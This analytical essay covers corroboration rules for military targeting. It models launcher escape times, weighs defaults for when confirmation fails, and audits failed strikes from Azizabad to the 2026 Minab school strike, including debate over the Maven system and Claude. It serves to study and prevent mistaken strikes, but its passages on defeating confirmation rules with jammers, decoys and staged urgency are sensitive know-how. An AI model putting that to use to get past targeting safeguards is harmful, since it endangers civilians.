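Suppose launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average, and are equally likely to leave in any given minute however long they have already been there. Their departures then follow an exponential distribution, and the share still in place after t minutes is:

e^(−t/30)

After 5 minutes, 85 per cent of launchers are still in place, and after 15 minutes, 61 per cent. In the worked example, two sources correctly confirmed 162 launchers. About 137 of them would still be there at the end of a 5-minute check, and about 98 at the end of a 15-minute check. If the weapon took another five minutes to arrive after the 15-minute check, about 83 would still be there.

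The result does not depend much on the exponential assumption. If every launcher stayed for exactly 30 minutes and radar first detected it at a random moment during that time, 83 per cent would remain after 5 minutes and 50 per cent after 15.

The longer a second source takes, the more launchers are missed for each wrong identification avoided. Staff who act at once on one source correctly identify 180 launchers and mistake 40 innocent trucks for launchers. If they wait 15 minutes for a second source, they miss 82 of those launchers and avoid 38 of the mistakes, assuming the farm trucks stay where they are. That is about 2.2 launchers missed for each mistake avoided, compared with 1.1 for a 5-minute check and about 0.5 for an instant one. A commander who considers a wrong strike more than 2.2 times as bad as a missed launcher should wait the 15 minutes.

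Staff can recover many of the lost launchers by changing the order of work. Suppose a radio search of the area takes ten minutes, or two if a receiver is already monitoring it. Comparing the two sources' reports and making a decision then takes another three minutes.

| Arrangement | Total delay in minutes | Confirmed launchers still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Radio search first, then the drone if radio supports a launcher | 25 | 70 |
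| Radio search and drone at the same time | 15 | 98 |
| Same time, drone assigned in advance | 13 | 105 |
| Same time, drone and receiver both assigned in advance | 5 | 137 |

Assigning only the drone in advance helps little, because staff still have to wait for the radio search. Parallel collection also uses far more flying time, because staff have to send a drone to each of the 1,000 flagged trucks. Searching for radio traffic first reduces that to 220 trucks. A command short of drones might reserve parallel collection for areas where launchers move often.

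Cutting the two-minute human review from the 15-minute check would recover about 7 launchers, while assigning both sources in advance recovers 39.

### How strict rules can increase losses

The Office of Technology Assessment drew a curve showing how a force's casualties change as its identification rules tighten. With no measures against friendly fire, a force loses many people to its own weapons. Tighter rules reduce those losses but increase losses to the enemy, because soldiers hesitate or let real enemies go. Total losses therefore fall at first and then rise. They are lowest at the point where one more restriction would add as many losses to the enemy as it prevented from friendly fire.

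The curve is a sketch without data, but one infantry officer's practice in Vietnam gives an idea of the numbers. During an assault, he accepted up to 5 per cent casualties from his own side's artillery, along with 5 per cent from the enemy, because he reasoned that stopping the artillery earlier would let the enemy inflict 15 per cent.

Trying to identify a target can also be dangerous. In August 1942 the US destroyer *Blue* detected a ship by radar in the Solomon Islands and crept closer for a better view. Lookouts on the other ship, the Japanese destroyer *Kawakaze*, had already identified the *Blue*, and its torpedoes tore off the *Blue*'s stern.

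How strict the rule should be depends on the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that US forces in 1991 could see and shoot farther than the Iraqis. Many of those who fired on their own side were in no immediate danger and could have taken longer to decide. The office suggested that stricter rules might reduce total casualties in such conditions, but conceded that slower fighting might have spoiled the encirclement of the Iraqi army.

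The curve also covers only the force's own members. A mistaken strike on a farm truck kills civilians, and counting them would move the curve's lowest point towards stricter rules.

The US Navy believed the 1991 air-combat rule was too strict. Many Iraqi aircraft fled to Iran during the war, and Vice Admiral Arthur thought long-range Phoenix missiles might have shot down more of them. Horner had answered the general argument before the war, saying that "the risk is higher than the benefit." Carpenter judges that destroying the fleeing aircraft would not have significantly affected the outcome. This was harder to know at the time because coalition leaders could not tell why the aircraft were leaving or whether they would return to attack from Iran.

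Critics made a more serious allegation in 1992, claiming that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape early in the air war and that it then shot down a US jet. The Department of Defense replied that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet, but US intelligence later attributed the loss to an Iraqi MiG-25. If the critics were also right about the rules, the strict requirements led to the loss of an aircraft and its pilot. Nobody can count the friendly aircraft that the same rules saved, so whether they prevented more losses than they caused remains a matter of judgement.

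### Strike rates in the 2026 Iran war

The air war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 put much more pressure on target checks. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) conservatively estimated that the United States and Israel together hit 1,000 targets a day at the start, and compared this with earlier campaigns. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) covers the first 13 days of US strikes. The total for the 38-day air war comes from Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026).

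| Campaign | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, first 100 hours | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| US in Iran, first 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| US in Iran, 38 days | 13,000 | About 340 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days of bombing in 2023 | 11,000 | About 480 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | Just over 3,000 | About 17 |

The figures come from the armed forces involved, which may define a target differently. They agree fairly well with a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

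These numbers don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Four teams working around the clock could give each of 340 targets a day a 15-minute check. At the same rate, checking 900 targets in the first 12 hours would have taken about 19 teams. Staff could also have checked many of them before the war, since Tollast and colleagues attribute the early pace to decades of accumulated data. The high strike rate is therefore compatible with careful review, though getting a fresh observation of every site would have been much harder than finding enough people to do the reviews.

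Little is public about what reviewers did. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight unclear. Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, could not say whether a person always approved strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. It is also unclear whether Central Command did the optional vetting of its intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

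After an exercise, the US Army set an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The time each person has for a decision also depends on how many people share the work. A hundred people who together made 1,000 decisions an hour would have six minutes for each. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says Admiral Cooper seemingly confirmed reaching this goal in Iran, because he stated that AI had reduced processes lasting hours or days to seconds. But he was describing the speed of processes, not the time a person takes to approve a strike.

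### Whether speed protects or endangers

Fast strikes can protect a force by destroying launchers before they fire. Defense One (2026) notes that Maven helps US forces act faster than enemies can react, and Stanley (2026) told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. According to DefenseScoop, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said during the war that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and drone attacks by 83 per cent. Fast strikes could explain the decline, but Iran may also have been running short of missiles or saving them. The figures don't show how much of the decline resulted from speed.

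CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Stanley similarly argues that people and machines both make mistakes and can catch more of them together. This is plausible if the software speeds up data gathering and staff spend some of the saved time checking. But commanders can also use that time for more strikes. Defense One concluded from the Minab school strike that targeting had become too fast for people to validate.

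British planners have gone further by making it a principle of the Digital Targeting Web, Britain's programme to connect its sensors and weapons, that legal, ethical and security safeguards "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards add steps and so necessarily take time. They are right, although the truck example shows that better preparation can remove most of the delay around a check without weakening the check.

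Some British practitioners have said that slowing down for safeguards is an unacceptable risk against enemies who ignore such rules. This argument has some force when the target is a launcher about to fire, but very little when it is a building that will still be there tomorrow.

A bipartisan US House bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Such a law would make it more important to decide what happens when that source is unavailable.

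### What to do when confirmation fails

A corroboration rule needs a default, an action that staff or software must take when the time limit expires. There are five main choices:

| Default | Best use | Main cost | How an adversary can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Fixed sites that threaten nobody immediately | A real target may escape | Block the second source |
| Keep watching | Moving targets already in view | Occupies a sensor | Use decoys to tie up sensors |
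| Take a reversible measure | A possible attack | May warn the enemy or disrupt civilian life | Cause repeated false alarms |
| Pass to a commander | Cases that need more information or authority | Adds delay | Flood the commander with cases or jam the link |
| Fire in self-defence | An attack under way | High risk of error | Stage an attack, or a report of one |

Holding fire while keeping watch is usually better than only holding fire, because a launcher that drives away is not lost if a drone can follow it. The earlier calculation counts every departure as a loss, so it overstates the harm of waiting when staff can track the truck continuously. The drone also gathers more evidence, such as whether the driver stops to unload hay.

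Reversible measures include jamming the launcher's communications, moving people out of its range and putting air defences on alert. Tollast and colleagues give the example of a headquarters near civilians, which a force might attack electronically instead of with explosives. Even these measures can do harm, since jamming may also cut off an ambulance service's communications.

A naval battle in the Second World War shows both the value and the weakness of a reversible test. The commander of the US cruiser *Montpelier* was ordered to fire at a ship he could not identify, so he had the first salvo aimed to miss. He then listened to the radio for two minutes, heard no complaint and fired to hit. The target was the US destroyer *Spence*, whose radio calls stopped the firing before it did any damage. The deliberate miss gave the *Spence* a chance to respond, but it would also have warned a real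 enemy, and the commander mistook silence for evidence that the ship was hostile.

Passing the case to a commander helps only if she can obtain another source or has authority that junior staff lack. Tollast and colleagues warn that senior leaders cannot follow hundreds of strikes a day over unreliable communications, so lower-ranking commanders will need the authority to decide. An unanswered request must mean "not approved", or an adversary could trigger approval by jamming the link.

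### Blocking the second source

It is often easier to spoil a source than to falsify it. An adversary who wants to protect a launcher can cover it with smoke, jam the drone or shoot it down. To stop a k-of-n rule from ever being satisfied, he has to block this many sources:

n − k + 1

When every source must agree, whether there are two or three, an adversary can prevent an identification by blocking just one. When two of three must agree, the adversary has to block two. Requiring all three therefore makes it hardest for an adversary to cause a false identification, but easiest to prevent a true one.

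He can also delay confirmation without interfering with the sources, by giving them decoys to check. Tollast and colleagues warn that false radio or radar signals may draw surveillance away from real targets. Suppose a command has one drone and must check two decoys before the truck. If each check takes 15 minutes, the result for the truck arrives after 45 minutes, when only about 36 of the 162 confirmed launchers would still be in place. Two cheap transmitters would have protected about 62 launchers, in addition to the 64 that escape during the original delay.

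An adversary can also trick a force into halting its own fire. In January 1945, a US division began an artillery barrage before attacking the town of Osheim. Nearby German tanks had waited for the barrage to start before firing on the leading American battalion. The battalion mistook the German shells for American ones, and the Americans halted the barrage. The division later adopted rules to complete planned barrages regardless of what forward units reported. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks those rules may have contributed to later friendly fire, because units following them also ignored genuine warnings.

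A command can prepare for blocked sources by checking in advance that substitutes are independent, then naming them. It should also record where and when sources fail. If drones repeatedly lose video near flagged trucks, someone may be interfering with the drones, and staff should send a different kind of sensor.

Jamming must not count as confirmation, however suspicious it looks. Otherwise an adversary could place a jammer beside a clinic, and the missing video would count as evidence against the clinic.

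### Staging urgency

An exception for emergencies creates the opposite risk. In the earlier cost estimates, defeating a two-of-three rule took 4 units, while faking radio traffic alone took 1. Suppose staff may attack on one source if a launch is imminent. A fake radio message ordering the launcher to fire in five minutes would both identify the truck and trigger the exception. Deceiving the system would then take 1 unit instead of 4.

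The exception also increases honest mistakes. If staff used it for one truck in ten, wrong identifications among the 800 innocent trucks would rise from 2 to about 6. The people most likely to use the exception are also under the most pressure. In air-defence training, crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors, because they had to decide when an aircraft was already very close.

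No sensible rule can make soldiers under fire wait for a second source. But self-defence depends on what the attacker is doing, whichever side it is on. General Omar Bradley recalled that American aircraft attacked his tanks in Sicily. The crews recognised the aircraft as American and lit yellow smoke to identify themselves, but the attacks continued, so the crews shot one down. They knew the pilot was not an enemy, but they had evidence of an attack.

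The exception should therefore cover only an attack that the unit under fire, or those protecting it, can observe directly. Staff should still corroborate any report that an attack is coming. An adversary might still fire a rocket from beside a school to provoke return fire, so the exception should permit fire only at the weapon or people carrying out the attack. The duty to limit harm to bystanders still applies.

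### A graded rule

A command can combine these defaults by requiring more evidence when the danger is low and the action is irreversible. For the truck and similar targets, the order might read:

| Situation | Evidence needed to attack | Time limit for the check | If confirmation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site, no immediate danger | Vetting and two independent sources, or three for a normally civilian building | Only the age limit on the evidence | Hold |
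| Moving vehicle, no sign of an attack | Two independent sources | 15 minutes | Keep watching, and start again if staff lose track of it |
| Vehicle that appears about to attack | Two independent sources, assigned in advance where possible | 5 minutes | Take reversible measures; a named commander may accept one source if a different one confirms the urgency |
| Attack under way | Direct observation of the attack | None | Fire only at the attacker, and stop when the threat ends |

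Staff could take reversible measures based on a single source in any of these situations, but the measures should lapse unless someone renews them. Otherwise a false report could keep a district's communications jammed for days.

Under the third row, a commander can act on less evidence, but one false message is still not enough to defeat the rule. If radio traffic identifies the launcher, the warning of an imminent launch has to come from another source, such as the informant. An adversary would again have to falsify both, which would take 4 units. The targeting agent should not be the one to decide that a case is urgent, and the log should record who decided and on what evidence.

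Major General Corder drew a similar distinction in 1991. He would not let pilots shoot at a lone aircraft just because it was unidentified. "What the hell is one airplane going to do?" he asked Carpenter. He would have treated seventy unidentified aircraft approaching together differently. His distinction was reasonable, but an adversary who knew about it could try to make one aircraft look like seventy on radar. Before relaxing the rule for a mass attack, a command should have a second source confirm that the aircraft are really there.

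## Checking the rule against strikes that went wrong

A command can test a graded rule like this one against strikes that went wrong. For each strike, an auditor has to establish what the attackers believed, which sources supported that belief, what those sources had in common, what evidence there was against it, and whether anyone had time to look for more. Some of the answers are incomplete because armed forces publish death tolls more readily than the intelligence behind a strike.

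### Informants with a local quarrel

On the night of 21–22 August 2008, US special operations troops and Afghan commandos raided the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan. They expected to find a Taliban commander, Mullah Sadiq, at a meeting there. They came under fire and called in air support, including a gunship. The US military first reported that 30 to 35 militants and only a few civilians had died. The United Nations mission and the Afghan government said about 90 civilians had died, most of them children. After mobile-phone video of the bodies emerged, a second US investigation, led by Brigadier General Michael Callan, concluded that 33 civilians and 22 militants had died.

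Villagers and Afghan officials said a local rival had deceived the Americans. The owner of the raided compound, Reza Khan, supplied guards for a nearby airfield under a US-funded contract, and his family was feuding with another strongman in the same business. The villagers said people had gathered that night for a memorial to Khan's brother. Afghan police arrested three men on suspicion of passing false information, and a court later convicted one of them, according to press reports.

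Callan found instead that the raid had rested on credible intelligence and that the troops had fired in self-defence. In 2010 a Senate Armed Services Committee inquiry described the gathering as a Taliban meeting that Khan was hosting. These findings leave the deception in doubt, though the civilian deaths are well established. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rival may report a real meeting for his own reasons.

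Because the raid was planned, staff had time to check. A second informant from the village might have belonged to the same faction as the first. The contractor's list of guards was a better source, because nobody in the feud controlled what the Americans could learn from it. The list would have given staff a specific reason to pause, though it would not have settled whether Khan was also helping the Taliban. Once the shooting started, the troops had direct evidence of an attack, and a rule about sources could do little more than limit their fire to the attackers.

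The first US inquiry also produced a false confirmation by citing a television journalist whose account agreed with the military's. He had accompanied the attacking force and seen the village from the same side on the same night, so his agreement added little evidence about who was under the rubble.

A similar accusation followed a US drone strike that killed about ten armed men near the Somali town of Galkayo on 28 September 2016. Two regional governments, Puntland and Galmudug, were competing for control of the town, and US advisers were working with Puntland's troops. The US military said it had acted in self-defence against al-Shabaab, the Islamist insurgent group. Galmudug replied that the dead were its own soldiers, who were on the American side in the war, and that Puntland had misled the Americans to weaken a rival. In November the US military accepted that the dead probably belonged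 to a local militia, not al-Shabaab. In its published conclusion, it did not endorse the charge that Puntland had lied.

Drone video can show men shooting, but it is poor evidence of which regional government they work for. The Americans seem to have relied on their partners to identify the men, and those partners had an interest in the answer. Asking Galmudug by telephone whether it had troops in the area might have corrected the mistake, if there was time during the fight. But if the men were attacking, the self-defence exception would have allowed the strike whoever they were, so a stricter rule would have changed what was announced about the strike more than its outcome.

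### Curveball

An informant's false reports can do more damage if they reach the reader through several organisations. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans gave him the code name Curveball and passed summaries of his interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly 100 reports from him. In 2011 he admitted he had invented the story.

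When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he cited four human sources for the mobile laboratories, enough to satisfy almost any rule that only counts sources. The presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005 found that virtually all the intelligence on the laboratories had come from one of them, Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that another of the four, an Iraqi major, was a fabricator, but nobody attached the notice to his original report, so analysts kept using the report. Another source who had supported the story recanted after the invasion.

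Some evidence contradicted Curveball's account before the war. He had described trucks driving into a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall blocking the way. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary, or that the Iraqis had built it to deceive satellites. Either was possible, but the only evidence for either was Curveball's account, which the wall contradicted. The only American official who had met Curveball before the war also doubted him, and said so in an email on the eve of Powell's speech.

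A provenance record for each report would have shown that the four apparent sources were really one or two. Staff had about three years to compile it, and the main obstacle was Germany's reluctance to let Americans question Curve Ball. It is much less clear that a more accurate count would have prevented the war. A CIA official replied to the email raising doubts that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said."

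### The Black Hawk shootdown

Nobody lied to the pilots who shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone and took the aircraft for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter. At least six checks might have prevented the mistake:

| Check | Result | What went wrong |
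|---|---|---|
| Flight schedule | Showed no friendly helicopters there at that time | The schedule did not give details of Army helicopter flights |
| Transponder query, general code | No answer | The helicopters were using the code for Turkey, where they had taken off, instead of the one for Iraq |
| Transponder query, encrypted code | A brief friendly answer, then none | The lead pilot treated the query as unanswered |
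| AWACS radar aircraft | No warning | Controllers had tracked the helicopters earlier but did not tell the fighters about them |
| Lead pilot's visual pass | "Hind" | He flew past fast, and external fuel tanks changed the helicopters' outline |
| Second pilot's visual pass | "Tally two" | He meant that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement |

The identification had less support than two pilots and a transponder test would seem to provide. The lack of a transponder reply was weak evidence, as it always is, and the second pilot had not identified anything. He had also heard the word "Hind" before he looked, so even a clear identification from him would have been influenced by it.

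The Army helicopters and the Air Force fighters belonged to the same operation but worked from different instructions. This explains several of the failures: the wrong code, the missing schedule entries and the different radio frequencies. The gap between the two services had weakened most of the checks, which looked separate because different equipment carried them out.

About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles. The helicopters threatened nobody in that time, so the pilots could have kept watching. Under an asymmetric rule, the pilots would have had to hold their fire until they had explained the brief friendly answer. Asking the second pilot which type he saw before telling him the lead pilot's identification would also have helped, and it would have taken no extra time.

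### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, US forces leaving Afghanistan watched a white Toyota Corolla drive around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Commanders expected another attack and believed the Corolla was carrying a bomb. US forces destroyed the car in a courtyard with a Hellfire missile, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had spent the day giving colleagues lifts and collecting containers of water.

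General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of Central Command, later cited more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Even if all were accurate, they mostly supported the claim that somebody was planning an attack, which was not in doubt. Staff needed to confirm that this car contained explosives. Their evidence for that was a stop near a suspected safe house, hours of video, and an expectation that the attackers would use a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

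Several drones filmed the car, but the people who watched the video shared one assumption. Bayes' rule helps explain how a long day of watching could add so little evidence. Suppose staff saw six things, such as men loading heavy containers, and each was 1.25 times as likely if the driver was a bomber as if he was running errands. Together they would multiply the odds by 1.25⁶, or about 3.8, even if they were independent. If one white Corolla in a thousand carried a bomb, the odds against this one carrying a bomb would still be about 260 to 1. If staff had already decided after the first stop that the chance was even, the same observations would raise it to 79 per cent, but most of that confidence would come from the starting assumption.

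The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. His review also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, although he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the identification before such strikes. Such a team would be much like the uncued reader described earlier, and eight hours would have been long enough to use one. Someone could also have tried to learn who occupied the building where the car had stopped.

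A plain two-source rule might not have prevented the strike, because an officer could have counted the warnings about a white Corolla as one source and the drone video as another.

### The school at Minab

Targeting staff had far more time to check the target at Minab than in Kabul, because it was a building. Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US–Israeli war on Iran. Teachers had already begun calling parents to collect their children because of the war. Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, which a local prosecutor later reduced to 156.

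Almost everything known about the cause comes from journalists' anonymous sources, because the Pentagon has not released its findings. Many of those sources describe the same internal investigation, so several articles may amount to one source. The Trump administration has not formally accepted responsibility, and the president at first blamed Iran. But video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next to the school, and only the United States was using Tomahawks in this war. Nothing reported so far suggests that anyone fed the Americans false information.

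Exactly what targeting staff believed about the building is still uncertain. In The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the target list identified it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the old classification was a naval facility. In all the accounts, the building appeared as a military site in records that nobody had corrected.

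The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guards navy base and had originally been part of it. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence was built between the two between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the main target database, in which each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating it. The Washington Post's source thought the body responsible for this site was probably either that agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, which suggests that responsibility was unclear even to people who knew the process. The New York Times reports that the agency's record labelled the school as a military target when it reached Central Command, where officers used it to create the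 coordinates. Two organisations had handled the target, but the second relied on the first one's label. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer starting from the same record would not have found the error either.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the people who developed targets never saw the note. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the database. A US official gave AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school up to seven years before the strike but the information had not spread far enough. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) described the same failures in a letter demanding the investigation's release, but they cited press reports, so their letter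 is not further confirmation.

The database made such failures more likely. The Decoder describes it as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

Another safeguard, the no-strike list of protected sites, was out of date, according to Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's office for civilian protection. He told AP that people in the office knew this, and that work on updating the list stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. If the school was missing from the list, a search of the list would not have shown that it was protected.

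### Warnings that commanders could bypass

The worst of the later reports concerns the age of the data. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, critical databases had warned of severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran. The sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Drawing on the same CNN reporting, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the platform staff use to develop targets included the alerts to recheck old intelligence.

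If that is right, the system had a working age limit, but commanders could override it. Such a warning would have shown them that the record was old, but not that the building was a school. With many old records on the list, most of them perhaps still correct, commanders may have seen the warnings as clutter. That is a reason to require them to name the target and record a justification for each override, so that nobody can dismiss a whole list at once.

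The optional vetting might have caught the error, but Central Command may not have used it for this target. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again. Intelligence officers who receive an old record are normally supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that The New York Times found the imagery in this case was seven years old. That is about 28 times the 90-day limit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set in 2016 for imagery used to estimate civilian harm.

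The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. Cohen's sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. They also say that leaders never ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence on a strike. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that stage and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

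In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission included the school strike among what it called "indiscriminate attacks" (Jeyaretnam, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, 2026). Just Security, relying on the preliminary US findings, thought that a mistake based on old records would fall short of the intent that international criminal law usually requires. But it considered the failure to check a fixed, visible site very hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

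### The dispute over AI's part

Many people immediately suspected AI because the US military was using the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's model Claude, in the campaign. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets and supplied their coordinates. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Officials familiar with the inquiry told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. They said Claude did not create targets directly, although it worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been compiling Iranian targets for decades, and that he would have been surprised if this site had not already been listed.

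Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Even an ordinary internet search would have found the school. The argument holds for software instructed to search the internet and compare old images with new ones, but an agent that reads only the target database will repeat whatever label it finds there.

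Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the old label without checking it. If so, AI may have given an existing mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". No public evidence shows whether Maven checked the label. It would help to know whether Maven displayed the record's age beside the target, whether it had access to the 2019 note, and whether anyone treated its ranking as a sign that the target was valid.

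On present evidence, people made the original error and failed to correct it. If the software contributed, it was probably by moving an old record through the process faster than anyone checked it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Some targeting experts want systems to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and alert a person if a target looks civilian. This might well have worked at Minab. But anyone can suggest changes to a public map, and an adversary who learned of the check could label a missile depot as a school or remove a real school from the map. The check should therefore trigger a review and never settle the identification by itself.

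### Whether a stricter rule would have saved the school

A rule that only counted sources could have failed at Minab as it would have in Belgrade. The database record and a satellite image both showed a building at the right coordinates, and an officer in a hurry might have counted them as two sources. The graded rule requires three sources for a normally civilian building, but that requirement might not have applied because the record listed this one as military. A command should not use an unconfirmed label to decide how much confirmation a target needs. It could require three sources for every fixed site unless recent evidence shows a military use.

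The more useful requirement is a second source on what the building is used for, which must meet an age limit that nobody can waive for a whole list. There seems to have been time to consult one, since the site could not move and planning had gone on for weeks. Commercial satellites had already photographed the site. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally review planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and the earlier calculation for 900 targets showed that, with enough teams, even a long list could be checked in that time.

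Fresh images do not guarantee a correct answer. Staff had reviewed the site more than once after 2019, and former military officials told Albergotti that a reviewer without older images to compare would have had little reason to doubt the "naval facility" label. The reviewer should therefore receive the coordinates and the question "What is this building used for?", without the label. A reviewer answering that question from an image of a sports field and three public entrances would probably have considered a school.

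A check also had to come before launch. One surviving teacher said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. If she was right, no one realistically had time to look at the first explosion and reconsider.

### Warning signs for an auditor

Several of these failures left marks in the records before anyone fired. An auditor can look for the same marks in targets that a command has not yet attacked:

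| Warning sign | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Several reports with no named first observer | Curveball | Whether they share a root |
| Evidence that supports a nearby claim | Kabul, where the warnings concerned an attack and not this car | The exact claim that each source supports |
| An informant or ally who would gain from the strike | Azizabad and Galkayo, as alleged | Whether a source outside his faction agrees |
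| A second observer who already knew the first one's answer | The Black Hawks | The times of the cue and of the second report |
| A contradiction explained without new evidence | The wall in Curveball's story | Who accepted the explanation, and why |
| Repeated reviews that never change the record | Minab | The date of the newest observation |
| A doubt stored in another system | Minab | Every system that holds notes on those coordinates |
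| Warnings dismissed in bulk | Minab, as reported | Who dismissed them, and the reason for each target |

Doubts recorded in other systems are the hardest to find, because the target file contains no reference to them. An auditor has to search those systems by location, since the analyst who recorded the doubt may have used a different name for the site.

A sign is useful only if it is more common in bad identifications than in good ones. If a dismissed warning preceded 60 per cent of wrong strikes and 50 per cent of correct strikes, its likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Investigations of failures provide the figure for wrong strikes, but almost never the one for correct strikes.

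### Strikes that nobody investigates

The same gap makes it hard to judge corroboration rules from famous disasters. In the worked example, radar wrongly indicated that 40 farm trucks were targets. A second source stopped the attack on 38 of them, and the other 2 were wrongly struck. The 38 prevented attacks would appear in no report. Investigators who studied only the 2 strikes would find that both sources had agreed each time, as the rule required, and might conclude that a second source is worthless.

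The rule's harms are just as hard to see. It also stopped attacks on 18 launchers that radar had correctly identified, and nobody would know the rule had spared a launcher unless that launcher later fired. Most commands have no reason to announce that they nearly bombed the wrong target. The false nuclear alarms described earlier are unusual because the public learned of the mistakes that officers stopped.

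Some wrong strikes go unnoticed too. For their 2017 investigation, *The Uncounted*, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Successful deceptions are especially likely to go unnoticed. A force that hits an empty decoy may record a destroyed launcher, and the adversary has good reason to keep quiet.

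Public accusations have the opposite bias. After an honest mistake, a local politician may find it useful to say that a rival deceived the Americans, and an air force may prefer saying it was deceived to admitting it was careless. The Azizabad and Galkayo cases therefore can't show how often informants succeed in directing strikes at their enemies.

A command can correct much of this with its own records. It should log every target that failed confirmation, along with the evidence available at the time, and later try to find out what the object was. Auditors should then draw a random sample of these stopped attacks and of completed ones, and judge the evidence before learning the results. Otherwise, when they know a strike went wrong, every doubt that was ignored will look obvious.

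Reviewers will learn more per case from stopped attacks than from completed strikes. With the worked example's error rates, about 1.2 per cent of completed strikes are wrong, so a random sample of 100 from a large campaign has a 29 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. Of the 56 attacks that the second source stopped, 38 were aimed at ordinary trucks. A random sample of 20 of those 56 would contain, on average, about 14 mistaken attacks that the rule had prevented and 6 attacks on real launchers that it had blocked.
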